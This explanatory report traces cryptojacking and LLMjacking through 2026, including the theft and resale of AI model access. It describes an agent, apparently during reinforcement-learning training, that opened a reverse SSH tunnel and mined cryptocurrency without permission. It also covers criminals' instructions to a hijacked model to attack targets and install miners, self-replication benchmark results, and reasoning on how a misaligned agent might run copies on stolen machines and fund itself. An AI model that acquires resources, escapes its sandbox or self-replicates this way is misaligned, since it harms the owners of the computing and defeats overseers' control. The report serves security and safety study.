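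Konoth and colleagues estimated that the measures they considered for evading detectors would cost a web miner between 40% and 86% of its income. For the largest group of mining sites they found, the more drastic measures would have cut estimated income from about $31,000 a month to $4,400. Many operations earned little to begin with, so even a detector that miners can evade may reduce mining.

### Nvidia's attempt to slow mining

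Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics processors, tried to build mining detection into its products. In early 2021, Ether miners were buying large numbers of the graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. In February the company announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum's mining calculation and cut its hash rate by about half. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards.

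Nvidia first broke the limit by mistake. In March 2021 it released a test version of the card's driver, the software that operates the card, containing internal code that lifted the limit on some machines. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. From May, it sold more models with a revised limit. Mining software recovered part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 it could run most of the limited cards at full speed. Four months later, Ethereum stopped paying miners.

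Nvidia had chosen a calculation that was unusually easy to recognise. Ethereum's hash function was public and fixed, and a miner who altered it would have produced worthless results. AI training would be harder for a chip to recognise, because developers can change a model or its code in countless ways and still get something useful. The chip would also have to avoid restricting other heavy computing work. MineSweeper's 28 false alarms show how quickly new kinds of software can undo a rule that once separated miners from other programs perfectly.

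Nvidia's limit was harder to defend because the people trying to break it owned the cards. Thousands of them had the time and a financial reason to experiment at home, and once one succeeded, everyone else could download the solution. Someone using a stolen cloud account has less control, since the provider keeps the hardware and can inspect or replace it. Nvidia's experience is therefore a better guide to chips that a determined owner controls than to machines in a data centre. Even with owners working against it, the revised limit slowed Ether mining on the affected cards for much of a year.

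### Traces that depend on mining

Many of these traces would disappear if someone used the stolen machines for other work, such as running AI models.

| Trace | What causes it | If the machines ran AI models instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mining software on disk or in memory | the mining program | disappears |
| Pool addresses and regular job messages | payment through a pool | disappears |
| Scrambling operations and matching counter readings | the hash function | disappears, and a different pattern replaces it |
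| Sustained processor load | any long calculation | remains |
| Higher bills and requests for more machines | renting more computers | remains |
| Misused passwords and open consoles | the break-in | remains |

The most accurate detectors are the most specific to mining. Gangwal and colleagues included a machine-learning program among the 11 ordinary tasks in their experiment, so their nearly perfect classifier was trained to classify machine learning as harmless. One of Sermchaiwong's harmless applications, a demonstration of AI models running in a browser, scored no more than 6.5% against any known miner, about a tenth of the alert threshold.

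Researchers could train similar detectors to recognise AI models, but these would help less. Hardly any company mines on its office computers or web servers, so finding a miner there usually shows that something is wrong. But many companies run AI models, and a stolen machine running one produces much the same readings as a machine doing authorised work. A defender would have to find out who started the job and who was paying for it, which a processor's counters do not record.

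A misaligned agent that used stolen machines to run copies of itself would also not need a mining pool or a payout address. It would still have to get the model onto each machine, and a large model would require a download of many gigabytes. That download would stand out on an office network but not at a company that moves such files every day.

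## 2024–2026: Thieves also steal access to AI models

A thief can use a large AI model without copying it onto a stolen machine. Many companies have accounts with providers that run models in the providers' data centres, and anyone who holds a company's key can send requests at the company's expense. Using someone else's paid or self-hosted AI model without permission is called LLMjacking, after "large language model" (LLM), the kind of AI model that reads and writes text.

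### Why a model's answers are worth stealing

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Providers usually charge for it by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. With each request, a customer's program sends an API key, which works like a password, and the provider bills that customer for the request.

Many people will pay for cheap access to a good model, so a thief can sell stolen access instead of mining coins. Unlike miners, who share a fixed supply of new coins, sellers earn more whenever they find more buyers. But they have to advertise, set prices and keep customers happy when a stolen key stops working, whereas a mining pool accepts work from anybody at any hour.

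A thief can also keep the stolen access and use the model's answers. According to Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), criminals who do this stay anonymous and avoid the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts.

### Sysdig's first estimate

Sysdig named the practice in May 2024 in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024). The report describes intruders who took cloud credentials from a server running outdated web software, then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Their script could check stolen keys for ten AI services, and it determined what each key allowed without sending the models any real queries. Brucato also found traces of a program that lets many people share a pool of model accounts without seeing the keys, which suggested that the intruders meant to sell access.

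Brucato estimated what such a theft could cost a victim. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand tokens of input and $0.024 per thousand tokens of output, so he used the average, $0.016. Amazon's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, and he assumed that the thief would use all of it in four regions, each with its own quota:

**(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day**

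No victim is known to have received this bill. The result also depends on Brucato's assumption that input and output tokens were equal in number. The same traffic would cost $27,648 if nine-tenths of the tokens were input, as when someone asks for short summaries of long documents, and would approach $69,120 if nearly all were output.

Sysdig soon saw heavier use of stolen access. CyberInsider reports that thieves made more than 85,000 requests on 11 July 2024 and had begun enabling inactive models in victims' accounts. Using Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model, raised the potential cost above $100,000 a day.

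### A market for stolen access

Brucato's suspicion about resale proved right. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

The researchers linked some of this activity to a commercial reseller and described a three-stage supply chain. Automated scanners look for AI servers that require no password. Typically two to eight hours later, other machines test which models respond and how good the answers are. A website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The seller advertised on the messaging services Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

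Cohen and Fogel point out that the 35,000 sessions came from several groups and that not every session was a theft. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools.

Much of the traffic to other honeypots is only scouting. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) breaks down 426,832 requests that reached 14 decoys in four weeks. About three-quarters were only for lists of models, version numbers and similar information. Just 5.8%, from 630 of the 11,312 addresses, were attempts to use a model without permission, and that figure includes tests. The most common test was a riddle about sheep in a barn, with new numbers each time so that a canned reply would fail. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy that received more than 113,000 requests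 in a month, only 23% of them related to AI.

Honeypots also miss much of the theft that costs victims most. The decoys imitated servers that anyone on the internet could open, but the largest known bills came from stolen credentials for paid accounts. The best evidence on credential theft comes from companies that investigate break-ins.

CrowdStrike, a security company, handled one such case in May 2026. According to Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (2026), the intruder had a key to a cloud account that could not at first use any AI models. The intruder gained wider permissions, completed the provider's requirements for model access, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's automatic limits slowed the traffic. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions. CrowdStrike concluded that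 many came from paying customers whose requests the intruder was routing through the victim's account, which would mean the intruder had buyers before gaining access to the models.

In November, Google Cloud published a broader account, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on Mandiant's investigations across several cloud and AI providers. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026). Google found that some criminals now specialise in breaking in, while others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. In one investigation, Google saw two groups working together in this way, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

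Besides stealing keys, one of the intruders used a web page to trick people looking for a shared AI service into handing over access to their own accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the page invited them to join a group of AI users.

### Victims' bills and thieves' income

Nearly all the published dollar figures are victims' costs.

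| Case | Victim's bill | What is known of the thief's income | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | up to $46,080 a day | nothing | calculation |
| Sysdig, later in 2024 | over $100,000 a day | nothing | estimate for a costlier model |
| Pillar's reseller, 2025–2026 | no total published | prices 40–60% below normal | prices the seller advertised |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | no total published | nothing | investigation |
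| Google's costliest days, 2026 | over $100,000 in a day | nothing | charges Google observed |
| Google's costliest cases, 2026 | up to $1 million in total | nothing | charges Google observed |
| One resale service in Google's report | almost $1 million | about $60 a month per customer | investigation |

The losses are large but sometimes exaggerated. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but Google's figure is more than $100,000 in a day, or a little over $400 in six minutes at a steady rate. The companies behind these reports also sell protection against the thefts they describe, and they have little reason to publicise victims who lost $50.

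The last case in the table is the only one with both the victim's bill and the seller's price. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that the service sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim company paid almost $1 million for the inference. The seller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost. Google has not said how many customers the service had. With 1,000 customers for one month, the seller would have received $60,000, for a cost ratio of about 17; with 100 customers, the ratio would have been about 170.

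Pillar's reseller offers a discount of 40% to 60%, so a buyer pays 40 to 60 cents for inference that costs the victim a dollar. The resulting cost ratio of 1.7 to 2.5 is more favourable to the thief than the ratios of about 3 or more in the two cloud-mining convictions. However, it leaves out the seller's expenses, and it holds only if customers pay for everything taken from the victim and the victim pays the provider's normal price. The owner of a self-hosted model pays for hardware and electricity instead, and may see hardly any difference in cost if the server was already running.

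Some attackers may earn nothing. CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for deliberately running up a victim's AI bill to cause financial harm. It found this more often than any other technique in the category of attacks meant to do damage. A large bill is therefore not enough to show that anyone made money.

A misaligned agent might gain more from using stolen access than from selling it. At the reseller's discounts, $1,000 worth of stolen inference would sell for $400 to $600, but an agent that used it would get the full $1,000 worth. If the victim's account offered the model the agent was built on, the agent could run more copies of itself without moving any large files. But the provider could stop all those copies by cancelling a key, so an agent that expected to lose access soon would have a reason to sell.

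### Stolen models that plan attacks

Some criminals already use stolen access to AI models for their own work. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed model servers to do the reasoning for an automated hacking tool. Researchers had found about 175,000 servers exposed to the internet that ran Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, in more than 130 countries.

That summer, Symantec captured a more ambitious plan using a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. Criminals sent it their complete instructions, believing a real model would follow them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the criminals told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal data and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model was supposed to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking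 a human for approval. A day later, the honeypot received a second request containing a script for installing Monero-mining software.

People chose these goals and wrote the instructions, and the model worked out how to achieve the goals. Symantec's researchers said in Poireault's article, "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work." This case therefore differs from those in which agents acted without human instruction.

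The decoy carried out none of it. The criminals set the limit of 100,000 steps, and nobody has shown that a model would have completed even a hundred. A commercial model might have refused. The criminals evidently expected this, because they included text meant to override its safety rules. A small self-hosted model might have started the task and then failed at the first difficult target. Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, but most were scouting, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed files, so the total does not show how many groups use such an agent.

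None of the individual techniques was new either. Symantec was concerned that combining them in one agent lets less skilled criminals run a broad campaign. Stolen inference also makes a long campaign cheaper. If each step cost one cent at normal prices, 100,000 steps would cost $1,000, and most of the Monero campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced earned too little to cover that easily. With stolen inference, the victim whose model access was stolen would pay for the agent's planning, and the victims whose computers did the mining would pay for the electricity.

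### Whether model theft has replaced mining

Morin (2026) writes in *LLMjacking* that "LLMjacking is the new cryptomining." Google more cautiously expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, according to Muncaster.

A case that Darktrace, a British security company, published in July 2026 directly tests the stronger claim. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that an intruder had taken over an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's staff and programs to AI models. The gateway had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to models from several developers. The intruder could therefore have tried to use or resell the model access that LLMjackers look for.

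Instead, the intruder used the gateway for cryptomining, and the activity was consistent with Monero mining, according to Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*. Vijayan notes in *AI gateways offer attackers the keys to the kingdom* that the intruder could just as easily have used the gateway to reach the connected models and data. Darktrace saw the mining on 12 June, the same day that Sysdig saw an attacker using stolen models to drive a hacking tool.

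The intruder may not have known what the server was for. An intruder can start earning from mining software without knowing anything about the victim's business, while selling model access requires buyers or a connection to someone who already runs a resale service.

A thief could also mine and steal model access at the same time, because mining uses the gateway's own processor while the models run in Amazon's data centres. However, the mining might expose the more valuable theft.

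This case shows that criminals sometimes keep mining even when they have access to paid models, though a single case cannot show how common either crime is. Other evidence from 2026 supports this. The criminals who contacted Symantec's honeypot wanted to use a stolen model to install miners. Gurucul's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) lists mining among the activities in a campaign against exposed AI gateways and related software. CrowdStrike reported a 171% rise in cloud-focused crime in the year to June 2026 and named mining, credential theft and misuse of AI models as the attackers' aims, but did not give separate figures for each.

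### Signs of stolen model access

Darktrace caught the miner because of where it sent its traffic. According to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026), the gateway downloaded a common mining program and then repeatedly contacted known mining servers. If the intruder had used the AI models instead, the gateway would have sent requests to Amazon Bedrock, as it normally did.

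LLMjacking is hard to detect mainly because a stolen key produces valid requests to a service that the victim may use all day. Shivam notes that no single request looks suspicious. Investigators have to look for changes in the overall pattern of requests.

| Sign | What investigators saw | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| New model subscriptions | services that victims had never activated | a team starts a new project |
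| Usage by one account | nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | a large batch of documents |
| Unfamiliar models or regions | one account using several of each | staff compare models |
| Spending | over $100,000 in a day | a new product becomes popular |

A new subscription is often the most useful of these signs because it can appear before the large charges. Brucato found that cloud customers had to request access to a model before using it, though providers usually granted it quickly. In several incidents Google investigated, the victims had never activated the services that the thieves used. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. An unexpected activation is nearly as clear a warning as finding a mining program if a company uses no AI models through its cloud account, but it means much less if the company's developers try new models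 every week.

Higher spending is a good sign of theft only if the theft is large compared with ordinary use. A company that normally spends $5,000 a day on inference would notice an extra $100,000 a day at once, because its bill would be 21 times as high. At a company that spends $500,000 a day, the same theft would raise the bill by 20%, an increase that a successful product could also cause.

The charges can also build up faster than people check them. In one of Google's cases, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, so a company that reviewed its spending each morning could have missed the theft until it was over. Google therefore recommends spending caps and a quota for each model, although limits set too low interrupt the company's own work. A thief who uses up the quota also interrupts that work, and the company may first learn of the theft when employees find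 that their AI tools have stopped working.

Reselling stolen access can leave a clearer trace than using it privately. In the CrowdStrike case, the thief's customers wanted different models and sent questions and documents of very different lengths, so the requests from one account suddenly looked like those of many unrelated users. The thief also sent small test requests to check that the service was still available. An agent using stolen access for a single purpose would not necessarily produce that mixture, and its requests could resemble those of the agents many companies now run, which send long series of requests at all hours.

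The text of the requests might reveal the misuse, since a retailer could see that someone was using its account to plan break-ins. But victims do not always have that text. Brucato found that Amazon's standard activity log recorded each use of a model but not the questions and answers, which were saved only if customers turned on a separate setting. The intruders in Sysdig's case checked whether the victim had turned on that setting.

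## 2025–2026: AI agents that used computing power without permission

In the thefts described so far, people decided to take the computing power, even when an AI model did some of the work. More recently, agents have used computing power without permission. During the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents used a third party's exposed cloud environment. In an earlier case, an agent mined cryptocurrency on the machines its developers were using to train it.

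### How a firewall exposed the mining

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built for programming and other computer work. ROME solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 24.7% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

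The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In each attempt, called an episode, the agent works on a task in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, by running commands and reading the results. The training software then scores the attempt, for example by testing whether the agent's program works, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely before the next round.

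Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like mining. The team first suspected an ordinary problem, such as badly configured network controls or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

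Wang and colleagues then compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block incoming connections from strangers, but in a reverse tunnel the inside computer makes the connection, and the outside computer can then use it to get in. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost. No task prompt included a request for tunnelling or mining, and the tasks did not require either.

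The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action serves a further goal and a side effect does not. The paper does not name a goal that mining would have served.

The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps, such as a code-editing job that tempts the agent to change protected system files. It also created examples of an agent completing the work safely. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

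The paper appeared on 31 December 2025, but the mining made the news only in March 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) and Axios described an attempt, while Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* said that the agent had mined. The paper supports Live Science's account, since it says that the mining took processing power away from training.

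### What the account leaves out

The paper's account of the incident takes up less than a page, and it omits most of what an investigator of a human cryptojacker would want to know:

- which coin the processors mined, with what program, and how much they earned;
- the address of the wallet and who controlled it;
- how many processors were mining, for how long and at what cost;
- how many episodes were involved and what the tasks were;
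- who owned the computer at the other end of the tunnel;
- the logs, including anything the model wrote about its reasons.

Nobody can therefore calculate a cost ratio for this case. The account also reports no payment and no attempt to spend, sell or move any coins. Mining earns money, so in that narrow sense the agent did try to earn some, but it may have been doing so for somebody else.

The wallet address is probably the most useful missing fact. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected thousands of wallets from mining malware, and a match would point to a human thief. An address copied from a mining program's instructions would suggest that the agent was following an example. If the agent had created a new wallet and tried to preserve access to it, the evidence that it was deliberately seeking resources would be much stronger.

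It is also unclear how the agent reached the graphics processors. The team's training software uses separate groups of machines to run the model, run the sandboxes and update the model, so code in a sandbox would not normally have access to the processors used for training. Either some sandboxes had their own graphics processors or the agent got out of its sandbox. The second would be a much more serious failure. The authors say that the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox, but do not explain how.

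A small program beside each sandbox was supposed to limit that sandbox's outgoing traffic, but Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught traffic that those limits had let through. The paper also does not say whether the limits were switched off, were too loose, or the agent got around them.

### An intruder or an employee

The team first suspected an outside intruder, which was sensible because mining was the most common use of the compromised machines in Google's 2021 sample, and servers full of graphics processors would attract thieves. An employee could also have been responsible. ESEA blamed an employee for the mining on its customers' computers. Training keeps processors busy all day, which would help hide some extra work.

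The main evidence against both explanations is that the alerts coincided with the agent's episodes, but the paper doesn't give enough detail about the match to judge how strong this evidence is. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once. If thousands of episodes were running at any moment, every alert would coincide with some of them, whoever caused it. The match would be much stronger evidence if each alert came from the same machine as the matching episode, or if the traffic began just after a particular command.

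The agent's logs are better evidence, because an intruder who installed a miner directly on a server would not have needed to go through the agent, and the logs would not show the agent starting it. If the researchers read those logs correctly, which outsiders cannot check, the agent's commands set off the traffic.

### Instructions or software from outside

Even if the agent started the mining, it might have been working for a thief. Its tasks came partly from public sources where anyone can publish, including more than 20,000 code repositories and discussions on developer forums. A stranger could have put instructions to mine in a file that the agent read, a trick known as prompt injection. Or a task might have required the agent to install a package with a hidden miner, as home users have done for years.

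Both versions fit the evidence fairly well. They would explain why the violations came and went without a pattern, since the mining would start whenever a contaminated task came up. They would also explain the tunnel. A tunnel needs a computer at the other end that is ready to accept the connection, and the authors say that the agent opened the tunnel and used it. A thief would have such a computer elsewhere on the internet, but a model in training ordinarily would not.

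The team's statement that no prompt requested mining is only partial evidence against this reading, because an agent reads much more than its prompt. The team also wrote that the agent took the steps that "led to" the network activity, which would be true even if the agent had only installed an infected package. The team clearly knew about such attacks, because it later planted malicious files and instructions in its own training tasks. Someone probably checked for them in this case, but the paper does not report a check.

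### Seeking resources or copying examples

Semafor connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that AI systems with very different aims may pursue the same intermediate goals, because gaining resources and staying in operation would help with almost any aim. The theory predicts that such a system would seek things like money and a route out of the sandbox. The paper's use of the word "instrumental" encourages this reading, and so does the fact that the violations recurred.

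The circumstances make it less convincing. The training software scored the agent on its tasks, and coins would not have helped it pass a software test. According to the paper, a round of attempts lasted hundreds of seconds. A processor earning a few cents an hour would make about a cent at most in ten minutes of mining. The agent would also have lost the coins when the sandbox closed, unless it had found a way to keep them. It could still have made a bad plan, but the paper doesn't quote any plan.

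Reinforcement learning could have preserved the mining without any such plan, even if the mining was useless for the task. If the agent started a miner during a task and then completed the task correctly, the high score would apply to the whole episode, so training might make both the useful steps and the mining a little more likely. This would fit the paper's phrase "side effects" and explains how mining could persist, but not why the agent first tried it.

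The agent may have picked up this behavior from its training data. Language models learn from text and code that include mining programs and many descriptions of hijacked servers. ROME's team also collected examples of debugging and system administration from developer forums. Probing a network, opening a way back in and starting a miner is a familiar sequence in human break-ins, so a model could reproduce it as a pattern it had seen. This explanation is weak because it fits nearly anything an agent does. ROME's team does not report searching the training data for similar sequences, which would have tested it directly.

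### A later explanation

In March 2026, an account called FutureLab2025 posted an explanation on the social network X. According to the post, a model was given the security task of investigating unusual processor use on a server. It went beyond the task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario", creating the kind of problem it was supposed to look for.

The account may well belong to the team. Alibaba's *ROLL*, the project page for the training software, names Taotian Future Living Lab as one of two developers. Three of the paper's authors also link to ROME under the name FutureLivingLab (He, Wang and Li, 2026). But similar names do not prove who wrote the post, and the post's story differs from the paper's in several ways.

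| | The paper | The post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happened | outside the intended sandbox | inside a strictly isolated sandbox |
| What the agent did | mined on graphics processors and opened a tunnel | simulated a miner |
| How often | repeatedly, over several runs | during one task |
| How the team reacted | first suspected an ordinary security problem | caught it immediately |
| Harm | higher costs, legal and reputational risk | no effect on anything outside |

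If the post is genuine, imitation is the most likely explanation for at least one episode. A hidden miner is a well-known cause of unusual processor use, so the task would have suggested mining to the agent. The prompt still would not have requested mining, which is consistent with the paper. But a staged miner in a sealed sandbox could not have caused the outgoing traffic, and the post does not explain the working tunnel to an outside computer. The post may describe only one of several incidents, or either the post or the paper may be wrong.

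### Which model did it

Newspapers and websites attributed the mining to ROME, but the paper's account of the incident refers only to "the agent" and "a language-model agent". The agent may have been another model that was generating training examples for ROME. The team used several models to generate these examples, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Anthropic's Claude, and had them work on tasks in the same kind of sandbox.

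The account's place in the paper supports this. It comes in the part about preparing data, before the part about training, and begins with the team running tasks to record an agent's behaviour. In response, the team built safety examples and used them in later training. On the other hand, the authors twice say that the behaviour arose under reinforcement learning, and they matched the alerts to records of that training. A model that only produces examples does not undergo reinforcement learning. An early version of ROME could fit both descriptions, if its misbehaviour led the team to prepare new data and train it again.

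If ROME was responsible, reinforcement learning may have encouraged the behaviour. If an existing model did it while producing examples, the cause must lie in that model's earlier training or in the task, and other users of that model might see the same behaviour.

The paper is fairly good evidence that an agent's commands started a miner, but poor evidence of why. Prompt injection, an infected package and imitation all remain plausible, and each requires fewer assumptions than the explanation that the agent wanted money. Only that last explanation would make this a case of a misaligned agent trying to fund itself.

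### Tests of money, computing power and copying

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, because researchers choose the task and can see everything the model does. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published the most detailed set in 2025, under the name *RepliBench*. They divided self-replication into four abilities:

1. obtaining resources, such as money and computing power;
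2. getting a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the place where its developer keeps them;
3. installing and starting the copy on another computer;
4. keeping it running there for a long time.

The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups, or in 9 counting only the hardest version of each task. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks required by banks and similar businesses, and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

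Those percentages measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which makes the threshold easier to reach than it sounds. If every attempt at a task has the same independent chance *p* of success, the score is:

**1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts exceeds 50% when *p* exceeds 6.7%. Suppose an agent had to complete four tasks in a row, one for each ability, with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt. With ten attempts per task, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. With one attempt per task, it would do so about one time in 50,000. A real agent could often try again, but a failed identity check or a triggered alarm might prevent further attempts.

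The researchers also tested the abilities separately, in environments they controlled. No model had to obtain its own money, steal its own weights and stay active on a stranger's computer in a single run.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a narrower ability, whether AI models could copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, from December 2024, they gave two freely downloadable models the tools to control a computer and told them to make a copy of themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights), succeeded in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in 90%. In a larger 2025 study, 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded, including one whose model had only 14 billion parameters.

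The Fudan results are higher mainly because the task was easier. The researchers supplied a suitable computer that already held the model's files, so the models did not have to steal, buy or break into anything. Any model whose weights are public can skip the second of *RepliBench*'s four abilities, copying its weights out of the developer's systems, because anyone can download them. Developers who keep their weights private may still be able to stop a model at that stage.

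Both groups of researchers told the models what to do, so the scores measure ability, not how often a model would try this unprompted. The scores are also old: Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. It is safe to assume that later models can do what it did, and they may also succeed where it failed.

### How an agent differs from a criminal miner

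Criminals hijack computers only to make money, so low earnings ended a lot of cryptojacking, probably including ZeroAccess's.

An agent that wanted to run more copies of itself could run them on stolen computers. The victim would pay for the electricity or the computer rental, so the agent might need no cash. Falling coin prices and specialised chips, which drove many human thieves out of mining, would therefore not discourage it. The agent would need money mainly to rent computers lawfully, buy services or pay people, and whether mining could cover those costs is a separate question.

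Hardware would limit an agent running an AI model much more than it limits a miner. Even cheap phones had enough memory to mine Monero with its original hash function. All of an AI model's parameters have to fit in memory for it to run at a useful speed. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes and can compress it to about half a byte with some loss of quality.

| Size of model | Memory at two bytes per parameter | Memory at half a byte |
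|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 28 gigabytes | 7 gigabytes |
| 72 billion parameters | 144 gigabytes | 36 gigabytes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 gigabytes | 500 gigabytes |

These figures leave out the extra memory a model uses while it works. A typical office computer has 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory in total, so it could hold at best a compressed version of the smallest model here, and would run it slowly. The largest model would need a group of expensive graphics processors, even after compression.

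A botnet of weak computers that works very well for mining may be nearly useless to an agent that needs to run a capable model. A mining pool can combine ten thousand such computers because each tries different numbers and none has to wait for the others. If a large model were split among the same computers, they would have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token, and home internet connections are much too slow for that to work well.

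However, even if only one computer in a hundred had a good enough graphics card, a botnet of 100,000 could run 1,000 copies of a small model. To run a large model, an agent would need data-centre machines. Their owners pay more for them, so they have more reason to check how the machines are being used.

Agents also have an advantage in maintenance. A miner that stops working stays broken until its operator notices and decides it is worth fixing. An agent can read the error message, rewrite its own software and try again at any hour, on each machine separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's difficulty with keeping copies running suggests that models were still bad at this in early 2025, but the work is similar to ordinary programming, at which models have improved quickly. However, repairs use some of the agent's computing power, and the agent cannot make them if the only machine running it fails.

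The threat of punishment also works differently for an agent. Ho and Parks went to prison, but police cannot arrest an agent, and if it never earned anything, they would have no payments to trace.

Running the model elsewhere, as in the plan that Symantec's honeypot captured, solves part of the hardware problem. An agent that did this could use weak machines, but only while it still had access to the model.

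## 2011–2026: Whether permissionless money lets a program fund itself

A program cannot open a bank account in its own name, but it can create a cryptocurrency address and receive coins there. If a hosting company accepts those coins, the program can pay for the computer it runs on. Bitcoin's developers noticed this within three years of the currency's launch.

### A file service that rents its own servers

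Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits the idea to a forum user called julz, who in 2011 described programs that would sell services for bitcoins and rent servers with the proceeds. Maxwell (2011), a Bitcoin developer, then worked out an example in *StorJ*, a website that would store files for anyone who sent it bitcoins. Each day of storage and each download would reduce the customer's balance, and the site would delete the file if the balance stayed below zero for too long. The site would use its earnings to rent a server from another hosting company and start a copy of itself there. The copy would set prices based on its own costs and, if it did well, pay for further copies.

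StorJ lacked what Maxwell called "sufficiently powerful AI" to find new hosting companies, so it would buy that knowledge from people. Anyone could offer a script for setting up a copy at a new company, but would have to pay the starting costs. The parent program would test the copy, send it customers and take a share of its profits. It would repay the script's author with interest only after the copy had proved itself, so a useless script would cost its author money.

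Today's agents can do much of this work themselves. In early 2025, the models tested in *RepliBench* could already rent computers from cloud providers. Maxwell also had a worry that is harder to fix: a program keeps its money on a machine that somebody else controls, so a dishonest host can take it. He suggested moving only to companies where earlier copies had survived for a long time. He also thought the programs might form corporations to own their assets, so even this design for an ownerless program made some use of legal identity.

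### Payment systems built for agents

Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer, gave a talk on such programs in 2013, and Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, wrote a series of articles about them. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402, a payment system that suits them much better than anything available in 2011.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains the name. The 1997 standard for web traffic reserved a status code, 402, for sites that wanted to charge visitors, but no payment system of the time could handle such small sums. A purchase with x402 has four steps:

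1. A program asks a server for something, such as an answer from an AI model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address.
3. The program signs an authorisation to pay and repeats the request.
4. A facilitator, an intermediary between buyer and seller, checks the authorisation, submits it to a blockchain and pays the network's fee. The server then delivers.

The buyer needs no account with the seller, and no person approves the payment. Stellar, which promotes x402 payments on its own blockchain, says that Coinbase wanted to "close the earn/spend loop" for agents.

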